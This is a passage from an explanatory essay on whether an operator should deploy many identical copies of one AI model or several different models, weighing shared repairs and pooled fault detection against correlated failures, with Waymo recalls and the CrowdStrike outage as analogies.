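An operator can fix a weakness in every copy by fixing the shared model, as Waymo can with a software recall. The operator can also pool evidence from all the copies, so rare faults appear sooner. Suppose the operator can find and repair any fault after one failure. If the example fleet has a single one-in-a-million fault, it appears after five days on average, and one repair ends it. If the operator instead runs ten different models with 1,000 agents each, and each model has its own one-in-a-million fault, each fault takes 50 days on average to appear, and the fleet has ten failures and needs ten repairs.

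Shared triggers remove this advantage. If the first occurrence makes 80% of the copies fail, the identical fleet has 8,000 failures before the first repair. The fleet with ten models has 800 failures on each of ten separate occasions. The total is the same, so the better choice depends on whether one failure of 8,000 agents does more harm than ten failures of 800. For the shop, the single large failure is probably worse, because staff can handle 800 stalled refunds at a time but not 8,000.

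A shared repair also has to reach the copies in time. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty rule in 78 minutes, but that did not restore the machines that had already crashed. The repair may also contain a fault, so releasing it everywhere at once repeats the original risk. However, if the original fault causes 200 failures a day, a two-day trial of the repair allows almost 400 more. Returning to the previous version is quicker, but it does not help if that version has the same fault, as every CrowdStrike version since February did.

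Identical copies are the better choice when they fail one at a time, a single failure is tolerable, and the operator can quickly detect and repair the cause, but not when the first failure could involve thousands of copies or do irreversible harm. An operator can keep much of the advantage of identical copies by running the model in separate groups and introducing every change in stages, but an outside trigger that reaches every group at once will still expose the same weakness in each.
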